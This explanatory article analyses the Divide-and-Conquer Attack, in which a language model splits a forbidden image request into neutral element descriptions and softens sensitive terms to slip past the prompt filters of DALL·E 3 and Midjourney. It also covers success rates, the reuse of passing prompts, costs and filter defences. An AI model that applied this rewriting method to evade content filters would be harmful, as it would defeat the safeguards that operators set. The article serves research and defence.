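# Splitting a forbidden image request into harmless-looking descriptions: the Divide-and-Conquer Attack and the defences against it

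## How image services decide what to draw

An image generator is a model that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E series. The companies that offer these models to the public forbid some kinds of picture, mainly sexual, violent and hateful ones, and enforce the ban by automatically checking both the prompts and the pictures.

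One way people have tried to get a forbidden picture past the checks is element decomposition. The user writes a neutral description of each element of the picture, such as the characters, their actions, the objects and the background, and joins the descriptions into one prompt. *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023) describes the best-known published version, the Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA), which uses a language model to do this. Whether the method works depends on what the checks examine and when.

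As a harmless example, suppose a service forbids pictures of surprise birthday parties. It allows pictures of cakes, dark living rooms and people crouching behind sofas, unless these things together show a surprise party.

### From prompt to picture

An image service first checks the text of a prompt with a prompt filter. If the filter blocks the prompt, the service refuses the request. Otherwise, it passes the prompt to a text encoder, a model that turns words into lists of numbers representing their meaning. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures.

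The image generator then starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the prompt steers this process. At every step the model estimates the noise once with the encoded prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference, which pushes the picture towards the description. A decoder turns the result into pixels. None of these steps applies the service's rules unless the developer has altered the model to suppress certain content.

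Last comes the image filter, a check on the finished picture, after which the user gets either the picture or a refusal. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, put the whole path into one rule. Let x be the prompt, F the prompt filter, G the generator (with its text encoder) and H the image filter, and let a filter output 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass". Then the service returns

T(x) = G(x), if F(x) = 0 and H(G(x)) = 0

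T(x) = a refusal, in every other case.

F checks only the words of the prompt, so it has to predict whether the picture will be forbidden. H checks the picture itself, which is what the ban is about, but only after the service has used the computation to draw it. Services rely on F largely because it is cheaper to run. Li and colleagues call prompt filters a common first barrier because they need little computation, and Deng and Chen point out that checking pictures is generally slower and more expensive than checking text.

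Image filters can also work well on some kinds of risky picture and poorly on others. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark of 6,432 prompts that ask for risky pictures, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested filters one at a time on an old version of Stable Diffusion. They generated two pictures per prompt and counted a prompt as risky if either picture was. With no filter, 79% of prompts gave a risky picture, averaged across 14 categories. One open-source image filter cut the share from 97.6% to 17.2% for explicit pornography, but only from 72.7% to 68.2% for scenes of theft. A second image filter had roughly the opposite strengths.

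### Word lists, classifiers and language models

The oldest kind of prompt filter is the word list. *Cosmos*, NVIDIA's family of video models, still uses one, which *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes. The filter reduces each word of the prompt to its dictionary form, so that "parties" becomes "party", and rejects the whole prompt if any result is on a fixed list. This is fast, and an operator can always tell which word caused a refusal, but the filter ignores context. If the list contains "surprise", the filter rejects a request for a surprised cat but accepts any description of a surprise party that avoids the listed words.

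On the 2025 benchmark, a word list reduced the share of prompts that produced a risky picture to 11.9%, compared with 17.0% for a trained text classifier. I would not read much into this ranking, because the test favoured the list. Zhang and colleagues had written the list for the benchmark's own categories, after finding existing lists too narrow, and had polished the prompts so that each stated its risky meaning clearly. Every prompt was risky, so the test also did not measure how many harmless requests the list would refuse.

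Trained text classifiers came next. They learn from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. A classifier turns a prompt into numbers and uses a boundary learned from those examples to judge whether it is safe. Deng and Chen mention an open-source one that a developer built by training DistilBERT, a small language model, on posts from a Reddit forum. Because a classifier compares meanings, at least roughly, it can catch a synonym that no one listed. However, it can miss kinds of content that its examples left out. In the benchmark just mentioned, only 1.3% of the explicit pornography prompts still produced risky pictures with the text classifier in place, compared with 62.7% of those for company logos and 58.8% of those for copyrighted cartoon characters. Its developer had not designed it for copyright. A service that adds a ban on surprise parties would have to collect examples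 of such requests and retrain its classifier.

The third kind of filter is a general-purpose language model that is given the service's written policy and the user's request, and judges whether the request breaks the policy. The operator can add a ban by adding a sentence to the policy. Because the model can consider the whole request, it can tell the surprised cat from the surprise party, and it can often infer what a roundabout description refers to. But it still judges only text, so it has to work out from the words what the picture would show. The same prompt may also pass on one occasion and fail on another, as Deng and Chen note.

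Some systems combine older and newer kinds of checks. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, describes word lists and classifiers used alongside a step in which ChatGPT rewrote the user's prompt. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a system that begins with policy checks by a language model. *Cosmos* pairs its word list with a language model for prompts that word matching cannot handle.

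### How researchers count successes and mistakes

Studies of attacks and studies of filters use different measures, some of which sound more alike than they are. Ten example prompts are enough to show the differences. Five are meant to produce a picture of a surprise birthday party, however they are worded, and five are harmless. The prompt filter decides as follows.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
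|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming at a surprise party | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Precision is the share of blocked prompts that were forbidden, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Recall is the share of forbidden prompts that the filter blocked, here 3 of 5, or 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter blocked, here 1 of 5, or 20%.

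Very different filters can have the same F1. A filter that refused all ten prompts would make the service unusable, but its precision would be 50% and its recall 100%, so its F1 would also be 0.67. Precision also depends heavily on the mix of prompts. If only five prompts in a thousand aimed at a surprise party and the filter kept the same error rates, it would block three of those five and 199 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to about 1.5%. A filter that does fairly well on a balanced test set may therefore be a nuisance in ordinary use.

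Papers about attacks calculate their rates from the forbidden requests. The bypass rate is the share of prompts that the checks do not block, regardless of what the picture shows. In the example, if the image filter also lets both pictures through, the bypass rate is 2 of 5, or 40%. The attack success rate is the share of original requests that pass the checks and also produce a picture judged unsafe. If one of the two pictures shows a surprise party and the other shows some people having dinner, the attack success rate is 1 of 5, or 20%. Another model usually judges the pictures, and the result varies with the choice of judge.

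CLIP similarity estimates how well a picture fits a text without using human raters. CLIP turns the picture into one list of numbers and the text into another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For an attack, the relevant text is the original request, because the attacker rewords the prompt only to get the picture originally requested. A cosine can reach 1, but when Deng and Chen scored the pictures from 100 harmless prompts against those prompts, the average was 0.274, so a score near 0.27 is an ordinary good match. Such a score does not prove that the picture shows the forbidden thing, since the dinner picture, with its guests and perhaps a cake, might score nearly as well as the party.

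### Why nonsense words lost ground

Many early attacks on image services exploited the text encoder's ability to interpret strings that the filter didn't recognise. The encoder turns any string of letters into numbers, even a meaningless one. Some meaningless strings produce numbers close to those of a real word, so the generator draws roughly what that word stands for. A researcher could use a program to find such a string and substitute it for the forbidden word. The prompt would then pass the filter, because no word list contains the string.

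The 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues found that all but four attacks of this general type produced ungrammatical prompts, which a grammar detector could pick out. The four exceptions used a language model to write their prompts.

Language models made that kind of detection part of the filter. Deng and Chen describe the checks in DALL·E 3 and Midjourney as having two parts, one that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones and another that separates coherent prompts from gibberish. A nonsense string may get an unsafe prompt past the first check, but it also makes the prompt incoherent, so the filter can reject it without identifying what the string stands for.

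Deng and Chen base this argument on how the filters work, and they report bypass rates only for their own method. Tests on simpler filters have had more mixed results. Li and colleagues applied several attacks to 150 unsafe requests and tested the rewritten requests on a classifier based on DistilBERT, which has no separate test for coherence. One nonsense-word method, MMA-Diffusion, got 4 requests through (2.67%), and another, SneakyPrompt, got 50 through (33.33%). The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with MMA-Diffusion's low rate. The method did well against the word list but worst of five attacks against the text classifier. The researchers' explanation is that the nonsense words still carried the risky meaning in the numbers the classifier worked with.

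So some of these methods already had problems before language models arrived, while others can still get past a service that relies on a small classifier alone. Even then, many of the prompts that pass fail to produce the intended picture. With an early version of Stable Diffusion behind the classifier, a third of SneakyPrompt's prompts passed, but its attack success rate was between 13.33% and 21.33%, depending on how Li and colleagues judged and counted the pictures.

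Swapping single words for gibberish was unlikely to get past a filter with both parts. A prompt now had to read as normal prose and contain nothing the filter would flag, and by 2023 anyone could have a language model write such text.

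## The Divide-and-Conquer Attack, 2023 to 2024

Deng and Chen of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) posted the first version of their paper on 12 December 2023 and revised it in February, March and November 2024. By the last version, they had changed the title, the test requests and the main results, but kept the basic method.

DALL·E 3 used a language model to expand a user's short request into a fuller description. In an early version of *Divide-and-Conquer Attack* (2023), Deng and Chen explain that this step gave them the idea of having a language model turn a refused request into one that would pass.

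Deng and Chen also distinguish two reasons why a service might forbid a picture. Sometimes one thing in it is enough, such as a copyrighted cartoon character. In other pictures, each thing would be acceptable alone, but the way they interact breaks the rule. They put most violent, racist and sexual pictures in this second group. Splitting up a request makes most sense for these pictures, because the parts really are harmless.

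### Decomposer, Polisher and Assembler

DACA gives the rewriting model three jobs, each with different instructions. Deng and Chen describe these as separate agents called the Decomposer, the Polisher and the Assembler, but a single language model does all three.

The Decomposer extracts the elements of the requested picture under five headings: character, clothing, action, belongings and background. Suppose someone asks the service with the party ban for a picture of Anna's friends surprising her on her birthday. The Decomposer might list Anna and four friends as the characters, a winter coat and some paper hats as the clothing, opening a door and jumping up from behind a sofa as the actions, a cake as a belonging, and a dim living room with a "Happy Birthday" banner as the background. The model adds details that weren't in the request, such as the coat and the sofa, from its knowledge of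 surprise parties. It also adds unrequested clothing in the paper's own example.

The Polisher then checks the elements for anything that a filter might flag even in isolation, and describes it by its appearance instead of its name or purpose. In Anna's picture the banner is the obvious problem, so the Polisher might call it a strip of paper with coloured letters. The sofa can stay as it is. The Polisher outputs a table of the sensitive terms and their replacements.

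The Assembler puts the replacements into the Decomposer's descriptions and writes the result as ordinary sentences. The filters that Deng and Chen had in mind also reject gibberish, so they might reject a bare list of fragments.

Describing things by appearance can make the picture less accurate. Given a description of a strip of paper with coloured letters, a generator may draw a banner with random letters, which looks less like a birthday. As the Polisher removes more, the prompt becomes more likely to pass, but the picture becomes less likely to show what the user wanted.

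DACA therefore splits up a request's meaning and softens the wording of whatever remains suspicious. Deng and Chen did not test either change alone, so their results show how often the combination passes, but not how much of this is due to the splitting. A paraphrase by the same language model, without splitting, would have been a useful comparison.

### The graph behind the prompt

Deng and Chen use a small graph, which they call an image ontology, to determine the order of the work. It has one node for each of the five kinds of element. Three edges connect the character to the clothing, the action and the belongings, while the background has no edge.

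The rewriting model works through the graph as follows.

1. For each of the five nodes, the Decomposer extracts a description from the original request and the Polisher makes a table of replacements for it.
2. For each of the three edges, the Assembler takes the descriptions and tables at both ends and writes about the two elements together.
3. For the background, which has no edge, the Assembler writes a separate description.
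4. A program joins all these texts, and the result is the new prompt.

If each step takes one call to the language model, a single prompt needs 5 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 14 calls. The edges link the elements to the right people. Without them, the prompt might mention a coat, a cake and five people but not make clear that Anna wears the coat and a friend holds the cake.

The missing edges are just as important. One node covers all the characters, so no edge represents a relation between two of them, and none connects them to the room. In the party example, no step is designed to explain that the friends are hiding from Anna or that they have come for her birthday. The generator can still draw people jumping up as a woman opens a door, and anyone who sees the picture will supply the explanation, even though no sentence of the prompt states it.

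Deng and Chen also point out that DACA does not need to query the image service while it writes a prompt. SneakyPrompt, the nonsense-word method, repeatedly submits variations and learns from the refusals. A service could in principle notice a user who sends many similar refused prompts, but DACA makes its first attempt without a history of refusals.

### Why a single pass was not enough

Deng and Chen first had one agent do everything at once. They report, without giving figures, that this worked less well for complex pictures, where the model had to keep track of several people and what each was doing. It also had trouble with objects that were sensitive in themselves, because these had to be carefully reworded as well as separated from the rest. They concluded that one agent could not do all of this accurately in one pass, so they divided the work into three jobs.

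In the early version, Deng and Chen describe two sets of instructions, a short one that did everything in one pass and a longer one that worked in steps. Their cost table suggests that they used the short set for copyrighted characters and artistic styles. With GPT-4, the fixed instructions came to 666 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a copyrighted character and 9,393 for a discriminatory picture, about 14 times as many. A cartoon character can be described by listing its visible features, but for a scene between several people the model must first break down how they relate to one another.

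### The test on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney

For the last version, Deng and Chen wrote 100 requests, about 20 each for violence, gore, crime, discrimination and erotic content. They confirmed that the target services consistently refused all 100, so any rewritten prompt that passed had succeeded where the original failed.

The researchers used six language models in turn to rewrite the requests, two from OpenAI (GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo) and four from Chinese developers (Spark V3.0, ChatGLM-turbo, Qwen-14B and Qwen-Max). The models produced 3,600 prompts in total, and the researchers submitted every one to DALL·E 3. The researchers report 50 to 100 prompts per request, but 3,600 prompts for 100 requests is 36 per request, or six from each rewriting model.

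The Midjourney test was far smaller. The researchers submitted 25 prompts to Midjourney V6, five per category, all written with GPT-4. Midjourney makes four images per prompt, so the test produced 100 images.

They called this first round the one-time attack, because they submitted each prompt once. In a second round, the re-use attack, they submitted selected prompts ten more times each. The table gives the bypass rates as percentages, with the one-time rate before the slash and the re-use rate after it.

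| Service and rewriting model | Mean | Erotic | Gore | Violence | Crime | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, GPT-4 | 74.8 / 83 | 44 / 75 | 65 / 80 | 86 / 85 | 92 / 90 | 87 / 85 |
| DALL·E 3, GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.2 / 78 | 26 / 70 | 45 / 75 | 76 / 80 | 72 / 85 | 57 / 80 |
| DALL·E 3, Spark V3.0 | 61.2 / 96 | 35 / 85 | 57 / 100 | 73 / 95 | 78 / 100 | 63 / 100 |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGLM-turbo | 69.2 / 94 | 36 / 80 | 65 / 100 | 91 / 95 | 67 / 100 | 87 / 95 |
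| DALL·E 3, Qwen-14B | 46.8 / 95 | 23 / 95 | 34 / 95 | 64 / 95 | 67 / 90 | 46 / 100 |
| DALL·E 3, Qwen-Max | 76.6 / 98 | 45 / 90 | 73 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 82 / 100 |
| Midjourney V6, GPT-4 | 64.0 / 84 | 40 / 80 | 60 / 80 | 80 / 90 | 60 / 80 | 80 / 90 |

The abstract gives the one-time rate for DALL·E 3 as "up to 76.7%". The table has 76.6%, which is the result for the best of the six rewriting models, and the average across all six is 64.0%. Qwen-14B, a fairly small model, got almost half of its prompts past the checks of DALL·E 3, a service that used GPT-4.

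The category of forbidden content affected the pass rate at least as much as the rewriting model did. Averaged over the six models, 81% of the prompts for violent pictures passed, 77% for crime, 70% for discrimination, 57% for gore and 35% for erotic content. With GPT-4 the erotic rate was 44%, about half the rate for violence. Deng and Chen expected this, because image services are generally stricter about sexual content. Erotic pictures may also be harder to split, because if a single element is forbidden, dividing the scene leaves that element just as objectionable. The low rate for gore fits this explanation too. The researchers did not vary the strictness of the filter, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

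All these rates are per prompt, not per request, so someone who tries six versions of a request is more likely to get at least one through than the rates suggest. That chance is hard to calculate because versions of the same request probably tend to pass or fail together.

The Midjourney figures need more caution than the DALL·E 3 figures. A prompt filter decides once per prompt, so the 100 images are not 100 separate trials. The one-time rates for Midjourney's categories are all multiples of 20%, as they would be if each category had five trials. The overall rate of 64% would then mean that 16 of 25 prompts passed, and the erotic rate of 40% would mean 2 of 5. On those counts, a 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 45% to 80%, which includes the 74.8% that GPT-4's prompts achieved on DALL·E 3. Deng and Chen suggest that Midjourney probably checked prompts more strictly,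 but the test is too small to show this.

The researchers could see whether each of the two services returned a picture, but not how it had reached its decision. DALL·E 3's language model could also rewrite a prompt before the generator received it, so the picture was not always generated from the words that had passed the check. The rates therefore describe each service as a whole at the time of the test, not the prompt filter alone.

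### Passing the check is not the same as getting the picture

The one-time rate is a bypass rate, so Anna's prompt would count as a success even if the picture showed no sign of a party.

The best evidence of how often the pictures showed what the original requests had asked for comes from an early version of the paper. In that version, Deng and Chen tested only DALL·E 3, with different requests: discriminatory pictures, pictures they labelled inappropriate, copyrighted characters and imitations of artists' styles. On average, 82.1% of the one-time prompts passed. But when Deng and Chen reviewed the pictures by hand, leaving out the artistic styles, only 18.9% of the one-time pictures contained the intended content.

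Even with GPT-4, the strongest rewriting model, 95.5% of one-time prompts passed but only 30.0% of the pictures had the intended content. With Qwen-14B, the figures were 75.5% and 10.0%. The average attack success rate per prompt was only about 15% if the share with intended content is a share of the pictures that DALL·E 3 returned, or 18.9% if it is a share of all the prompts.

The reviewers were strict. For example, they rejected a picture of a famous cartoon mouse if its feet were the wrong colour, although it might have satisfied someone who wanted a recognisable copy, and the company that owned the character might have objected to it. The strictness probably matters less for the discriminatory pictures, where such colour details are rarely important, but the shares were low there too, from 5% with Qwen-14B to 23% with GPT-4.

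The human reviewers found the intended content in 34.7% of the pictures from re-used prompts. The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether these pictures were suitable for an exhibition, and it flagged 47.4% as inappropriate. Which judge flagged more depended on the category, although Deng and Chen describe GPT-4 as the more aggressive one. On average across the six rewriting models, GPT-4 flagged 64% of the pictures of copyrighted characters, while the reviewers found the intended content in 30%. For discriminatory pictures, the figures were 20% for GPT-4 and 28% for the reviewers. The two were also answering different questions, since a picture can be unsuitable for an exhibition without matching the original request.

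For artistic styles, the researchers relied on GPT-4 alone because they found it too hard to judge infringement by eye. GPT-4 flagged 72 of 600 pictures as possible infringements but correctly identified what was infringed in only 2 of them. A low rate of flagged pictures may therefore be partly because GPT-4 has trouble recognising styles.

In the last version, Deng and Chen no longer report a human review. They rely on the pictures' CLIP similarity to the original request, using the average for harmless prompts, 0.274, as the reference. Pictures from re-used prompts scored near or above this reference, and those from one-time prompts scored lower. Deng and Chen conclude that the pictures from re-used prompts match the original requests well.

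The early results show why that conclusion is too strong. Their reference score was 0.272, from 50 pictures made with five harmless prompts. The re-use pictures averaged between 0.268 and 0.281, depending on the rewriting model, so by this measure they were good matches too. But human reviewers found the intended content in only about a third of them. Many of the others may have had the right people and setting but lacked the thing that made the request forbidden.

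### Using the same prompt again

The re-use rates are higher than the one-time rates in most categories. The abstract highlights re-use rates of up to 98% for DALL·E 3 and 84% for Midjourney, but these figures measure something narrower than they appear to.

For DALL·E 3, Deng and Chen chose 180 prompts based on the quality of the pictures the prompts had produced the first time, then submitted each one ten more times, for a total of 1,800 attempts. Only prompts that had produced a picture were eligible, so all 180 had already passed once. For Midjourney, they chose the five prompts whose pictures best matched the original requests and submitted each ten more times. Each submission produced four pictures, which made 200 images.

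To see the effect of this selection, suppose a filter always blocks the same half of all rewritten prompts and always passes the other half. The one-time bypass rate is 50%. If a researcher then resubmits only the prompts that passed, the re-use rate is 100%, although the filter is no weaker. The re-use rate measures how consistently the filter repeats an earlier mistake.

Of the six rewriting models, Qwen-14B did worst in the one-time test, with 46.8%, but reached 95% in the re-use test. GPT-4 was second best in the one-time test and second worst in the re-use test. A weak rewriting model produced fewer prompts that passed, but those that did pass kept passing when re-used.

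A language model's output for the same prompt can vary, so a prompt that passed once might have passed by luck, but this was not the case for most of the selected prompts. Half of them passed in all ten further attempts, and according to Deng and Chen each of the others passed at least six times. For erotic content with GPT-4 as the rewriting model, the rate was 44% for new prompts and 75% for selected ones. A user who found one working prompt could therefore store and share it, and an operator who learned of it would have a good reason to block that specific prompt.

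The precision of the figures is less certain. If the 180 prompts were spread evenly over five categories and six models, each re-use rate in the DALL·E 3 rows would be based on six prompts and 60 submissions. Rates based on 60 submissions would probably include values such as 83% or 92%, but all 30 are multiples of 5%, so the researchers may have rounded them or used fewer submissions. Midjourney had five prompts for five categories, which suggests one prompt each, so the rate for a category would show only how a single prompt fared.

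### Why the headline figures changed

Sources give two sets of success rates for DACA, depending on which version of the paper they used. In an early abstract, Deng and Chen claimed a "comprehensive success rate" above 85% for DALL·E 3 and a success rate above 75% for Midjourney V6. In the last abstract, they reported success rates of up to 76.7% and 64%, respectively.

The most likely explanation is that the early figures combined the two rounds of testing. The last abstract reports them separately, with 76.7% and 64% for the one-time attack and 98% and 84% for the re-use attack. The average of 76.7% and 98% is about 87%, and the average of 64% and 84% is 74%. These are close to the early claims, although 74% is just short of "above 75%". The early abstract does not define "comprehensive", so the match is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, part of the early success rate came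 from prompts that the researchers had chosen because they worked.

The test requests also changed between revisions. The early test that covered only DALL·E 3 had one-time and re-use averages of 82.1% and 92.9%. Half of its categories concerned copyright, and such requests often passed more easily. With Qwen-14B, 90% of the prompts for copyrighted characters passed, compared with 67% for discriminatory pictures. The last version has no copyright category and includes gore and erotic content, which had the lowest one-time rates.

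Results differed even for discriminatory pictures, the category that kept its name. The one-time rate with Qwen-14B fell from 67% in the early test to 46% in the last version, while the rate with ChatGLM-turbo rose from 70% to 87%. The requests may have differed, and OpenAI may have adjusted its filter between the tests, so comparing the headline figures cannot show whether DALL·E 3 became harder to attack during 2024.

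The one-time figures of 76.7% and 64% are better to quote, as long as the reader knows that 76.7% comes from the best of six rewriting models and 64% from 25 prompts. Both are bypass rates, not attack success rates.

### Adding one sentence at a time

Deng and Chen also tested how the meaning builds up by giving DALL·E 3 one finished prompt a sentence at a time and having it draw a new picture after each addition. They measured the CLIP similarity between each picture and the original request. The score rose step by step as the sentences added more elements.

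In the party example, the series might begin with a dim living room, followed by people behind a sofa, then Anna at the door, then the cake. Someone who saw only the first picture would have no reason to think of a party, but the full series would clearly suggest one. This is why the researchers argue that the combined meaning becomes apparent only when all the elements appear together.

However, the test uses only one example, and the score would probably rise in the same way for a harmless request. If someone wanted a picture of a farmer feeding chickens and added the farmyard, the farmer and the chickens in turn, each addition would bring the picture closer to the text. The result confirms that the separate descriptions add up to something close to the original request, but it does not show at what point the picture becomes one that the service forbids. Finding that out would require a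 judge to assess each picture against the rules.

### Cost, limits and disclosure

The attack was cheap. In the last version of their paper, Deng and Chen put the cost of one prompt at $0.035 with GPT-4, or about 28 prompts per dollar, and estimate that Qwen-14B could produce up to 83 per dollar. An early claim of 1,000 attacks per dollar was true only of some requests. The early cost table puts a Qwen-14B prompt at about $0.001 for a copyrighted character or an artistic style, but about $0.012 for a discriminatory picture, or roughly 82 per dollar.

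The GPT-4 estimate may be somewhat too low. The early version has 9,393 tokens of fixed instructions for a discriminatory picture. Those would cost about $0.028 at the GPT-4 input price listed in the last version, $0.003 per thousand tokens, but both versions give $0.009. Even if the estimate is wrong, the total would still be only a few cents, so money was no real obstacle.

The method worked less well when the graph was too coarse for the picture. Deng and Chen observed that pictures of violence, crime and discrimination matched the original requests better than pictures of gore and erotic content. They attribute this to the five kinds of element, which did not separate the sensitive details of a gory or erotic scene. In a violent scene, separating the person who acts from the person affected was enough to hide much of the meaning. This agrees with their earlier distinction between pictures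 forbidden because of one thing and pictures forbidden because of an interaction. DACA is best suited to interactions, where any single phrase is also least likely to trigger a filter.

The researchers attribute the weakness to an imperfect match between how models represent text and how they represent pictures, so that a filter covers only some of the ways to describe a scene. They suggest checking the finished picture with a model that can interpret images. GPT-4's review of the early pictures made them somewhat optimistic about this defence, but they expect the extra cost and delay to discourage services from adopting it. They also consider summarising a long prompt before checking it.

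Deng and Chen reported the attack to OpenAI through its online portal and by email, before or around the time they made these suggestions public. In the last version, they state more generally that they informed the relevant stakeholders, without naming Midjourney. They hoped developers would use DACA for red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before others do.

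They also published their code, the 100 requests and some of the prompts that had worked. Developers could use this material to test their filters, as could anyone trying to get past them. Other researchers could also repeat the attack with newer models. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran the original code with GPT-5.4 as the rewriting model.

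## Why a check on the wording can miss the combined meaning

A prompt filter has to predict what a picture will show from the text alone. DACA often defeated that prediction, but Deng and Chen could not inspect the filters of DALL·E 3 or Midjourney, so they could not determine why. Three explanations are plausible. The ban may concern a relation between the elements, so that no single element reveals the forbidden content. The filter may have learned only some of the many possible descriptions of a picture. Or the filter and the generator may represent the same text differently, because they serve different purposes and usually contain different text encoders. All three may apply to the same prompt, but they call for different remedies. For example, teaching a filter more synonyms does not help it recognise a forbidden relation between elements.

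### The same elements in another arrangement

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, define the relational case formally. Let v₁, …, vₙ be concepts that a picture can show, let G be the generator, and let u be an ideal judgement that gives 1 for "forbidden" and 0 for "allowed". The problem arises when

u(vᵢ) = 0 for every i, but u(G(v₁, …, vₙ)) = 1.

The concepts are each acceptable alone but unacceptable when combined in one picture. The definition depends on the picture, so a prompt does not count if the generator fails to draw its elements.

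Anna's surprise party fits this definition. Its five main elements are a dim living room, people crouching behind a sofa, a woman opening a door, a cake and a strip of paper with coloured letters. A second picture could have the same five elements but show Anna on her way out while her friends look behind the sofa for a lost earring. Only the first picture breaks the ban. A filter based only on the list of elements must treat both prompts the same, so it will be wrong about one of them however accurately it rates each element.

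### Five scores of 0.1

Suppose a filter gives each element a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks a prompt whose overall score reaches 0.5. Each of Anna's five elements gets 0.1, because each appears in plenty of harmless pictures. The filter could combine the scores in several ways:

Maximum: 0.1

Mean: (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.1

Chance that at least one element is forbidden: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

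The prompt passes under every rule. The "at least one" rule comes closest to blocking it. This rule treats each score as the probability that the element is forbidden on its own, and assumes that these probabilities are independent. Its result rises with each added element, even when the combination is harmless, so in effect it penalises detail. A description of a kitchen with seven elements, each scored 0.1, would reach 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52, and the filter would refuse it while accepting the party prompt.

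Real classifiers evaluate the whole prompt and don't have to score its elements one by one. The calculation applies to them only to the extent that their score for a prompt is effectively the sum of scores for its parts.

### The same elements as evidence

It is more useful to ask how likely the whole picture is to show a surprise party. We can calculate this with Bayes' theorem if we know how common requests for such pictures are and how strongly each element points to one.

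Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 aims at a surprise party. Suppose also that each of the five elements appears in 60% of those prompts and in 20% of all others. Each element then has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 20 = 3, meaning that its presence triples the odds. If the elements occur independently within each group of prompts, the ratios multiply:

Odds before looking at the prompt: 1 to 999

Combined likelihood ratio: 3⁵ = 243

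Odds after finding all five elements: 243 to 999

Probability: 243 ÷ (243 + 999) = 0.196, or about 20%

The evidence makes a surprise party almost 200 times as probable as before. Still, only one in five prompts with these elements is meant to produce one, so a filter that blocks only at a probability of 50% or more lets them all through.

The operator could lower the threshold, but this has a drawback, which an example of a million prompts with the same rates can illustrate. A missing element halves the odds that a prompt describes a surprise party, because it is missing from 40% of the surprise party prompts and 80% of the others.

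| Threshold | Prompts blocked | Surprise party prompts blocked, out of 1,000 | Harmless prompts blocked, out of 999,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Those with all five elements | 78 | 320 |
| 3% | Those with four or five | 337 | 6,713 |
| 0.5% | Those with three or more | 683 | 57,862 |

To catch about two thirds of the surprise parties, the filter has to refuse almost 6% of harmless prompts, or 85 for every party it catches. The 10% threshold appears to refuse far fewer. It would also catch a prompt that carefully described all five elements, as DACA's prompts do. Each element an attacker adds therefore makes the prompt a little easier to detect for a filter that combines evidence.

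### When the elements are not independent

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Cakes, groups of people and paper decorations often appear together in ordinary birthday dinner pictures. If the cake, the people and the paper strip always appeared together, they would count as one piece of evidence instead of three. The combined ratio would then be 3³ = 27, and the probability would be 27 ÷ (27 + 999), or 2.6%. A filter that still multiplied all five ratios would calculate 20% and refuse too many requests for harmless dinner pictures.

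Dependence can also help the filter. Under independence, all five elements appear together in 7.8% of surprise party prompts and in 32 of every 100,000 harmless ones. If harmless prompts hardly ever combine a cake, a dim room and people behind a sofa, the true figure for them might be 1 in 100,000. The combined ratio would then be 7,776 and the probability 89%, enough for a filter with the original threshold of 50% to block the prompt. Each element alone would still have a ratio of 3, so the additional evidence would come entirely from knowing which elements rarely occur together in harmless prompts.

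A filter can only use that evidence if it has learned about combinations of elements. A vocabulary of 1,000 elements gives 499,500 pairs and about 8.25 trillion sets of five. No training set can include them all, so the filter must generalise from the combinations it was trained on.

### Tests with harmless parts

Zhang, Liang and colleagues built a test set called TwoHamsters, named after hamsters, which are peaceful alone but fight when housed together. It contains 5,851 prompts based on 51 pairs of concepts, and each prompt combines two acceptable concepts into an unacceptable picture. The researchers excluded disguised wording and nonsense strings, so the set comes closer than DACA to isolating the effect of the relation between concepts.

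When Zhang and colleagues ran existing filters on these cases, a text classifier caught 83% of the prompts, but the accuracy and precision they report imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe cases, much as a filter with a low threshold would. The result is therefore weaker evidence that checks on wording can catch relations between concepts than the 83% suggests. The prompts may also have been easier to catch than neutral descriptions. A language model wrote them under instructions to bring out the risk through the interaction of the two concepts instead of merely listing them, which probably left traces in the wording.

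Filters that looked only at the pictures could not use such traces. The best of them caught 53%, while Stable Diffusion's built-in filter caught none. Its developers had aimed it mainly at sexual content, so its failure is weak evidence of how hard relations are to recognise.

The generators offered little protection of their own. Through its API, OpenAI's GPT-image-2 produced the unacceptable combination for 84% of 510 written prompts. The open model FLUX.1 did so for 98% of the full set, but the researchers had used FLUX.1's pictures to decide which prompts to keep, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. Some older models seemed safer only because they often failed to draw both concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the unacceptable result for 59% of the prompts, but for only 15% of those where both concepts appeared in the picture.

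A set of pictures can also convey something harmful even when each picture is harmless on its own. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested moderation services and models on 287 such sets and 287 safe ones.

| System | Harmful sets caught | Safe sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 33% |
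| MiShield-8B, trained for this task | 92% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 caught nearly all the harmful sets but also flagged a third of the safe ones, a trade-off like the one in the threshold example. MiShield-8B shows that training can improve this trade-off, although its training and test sets came from the same collection.

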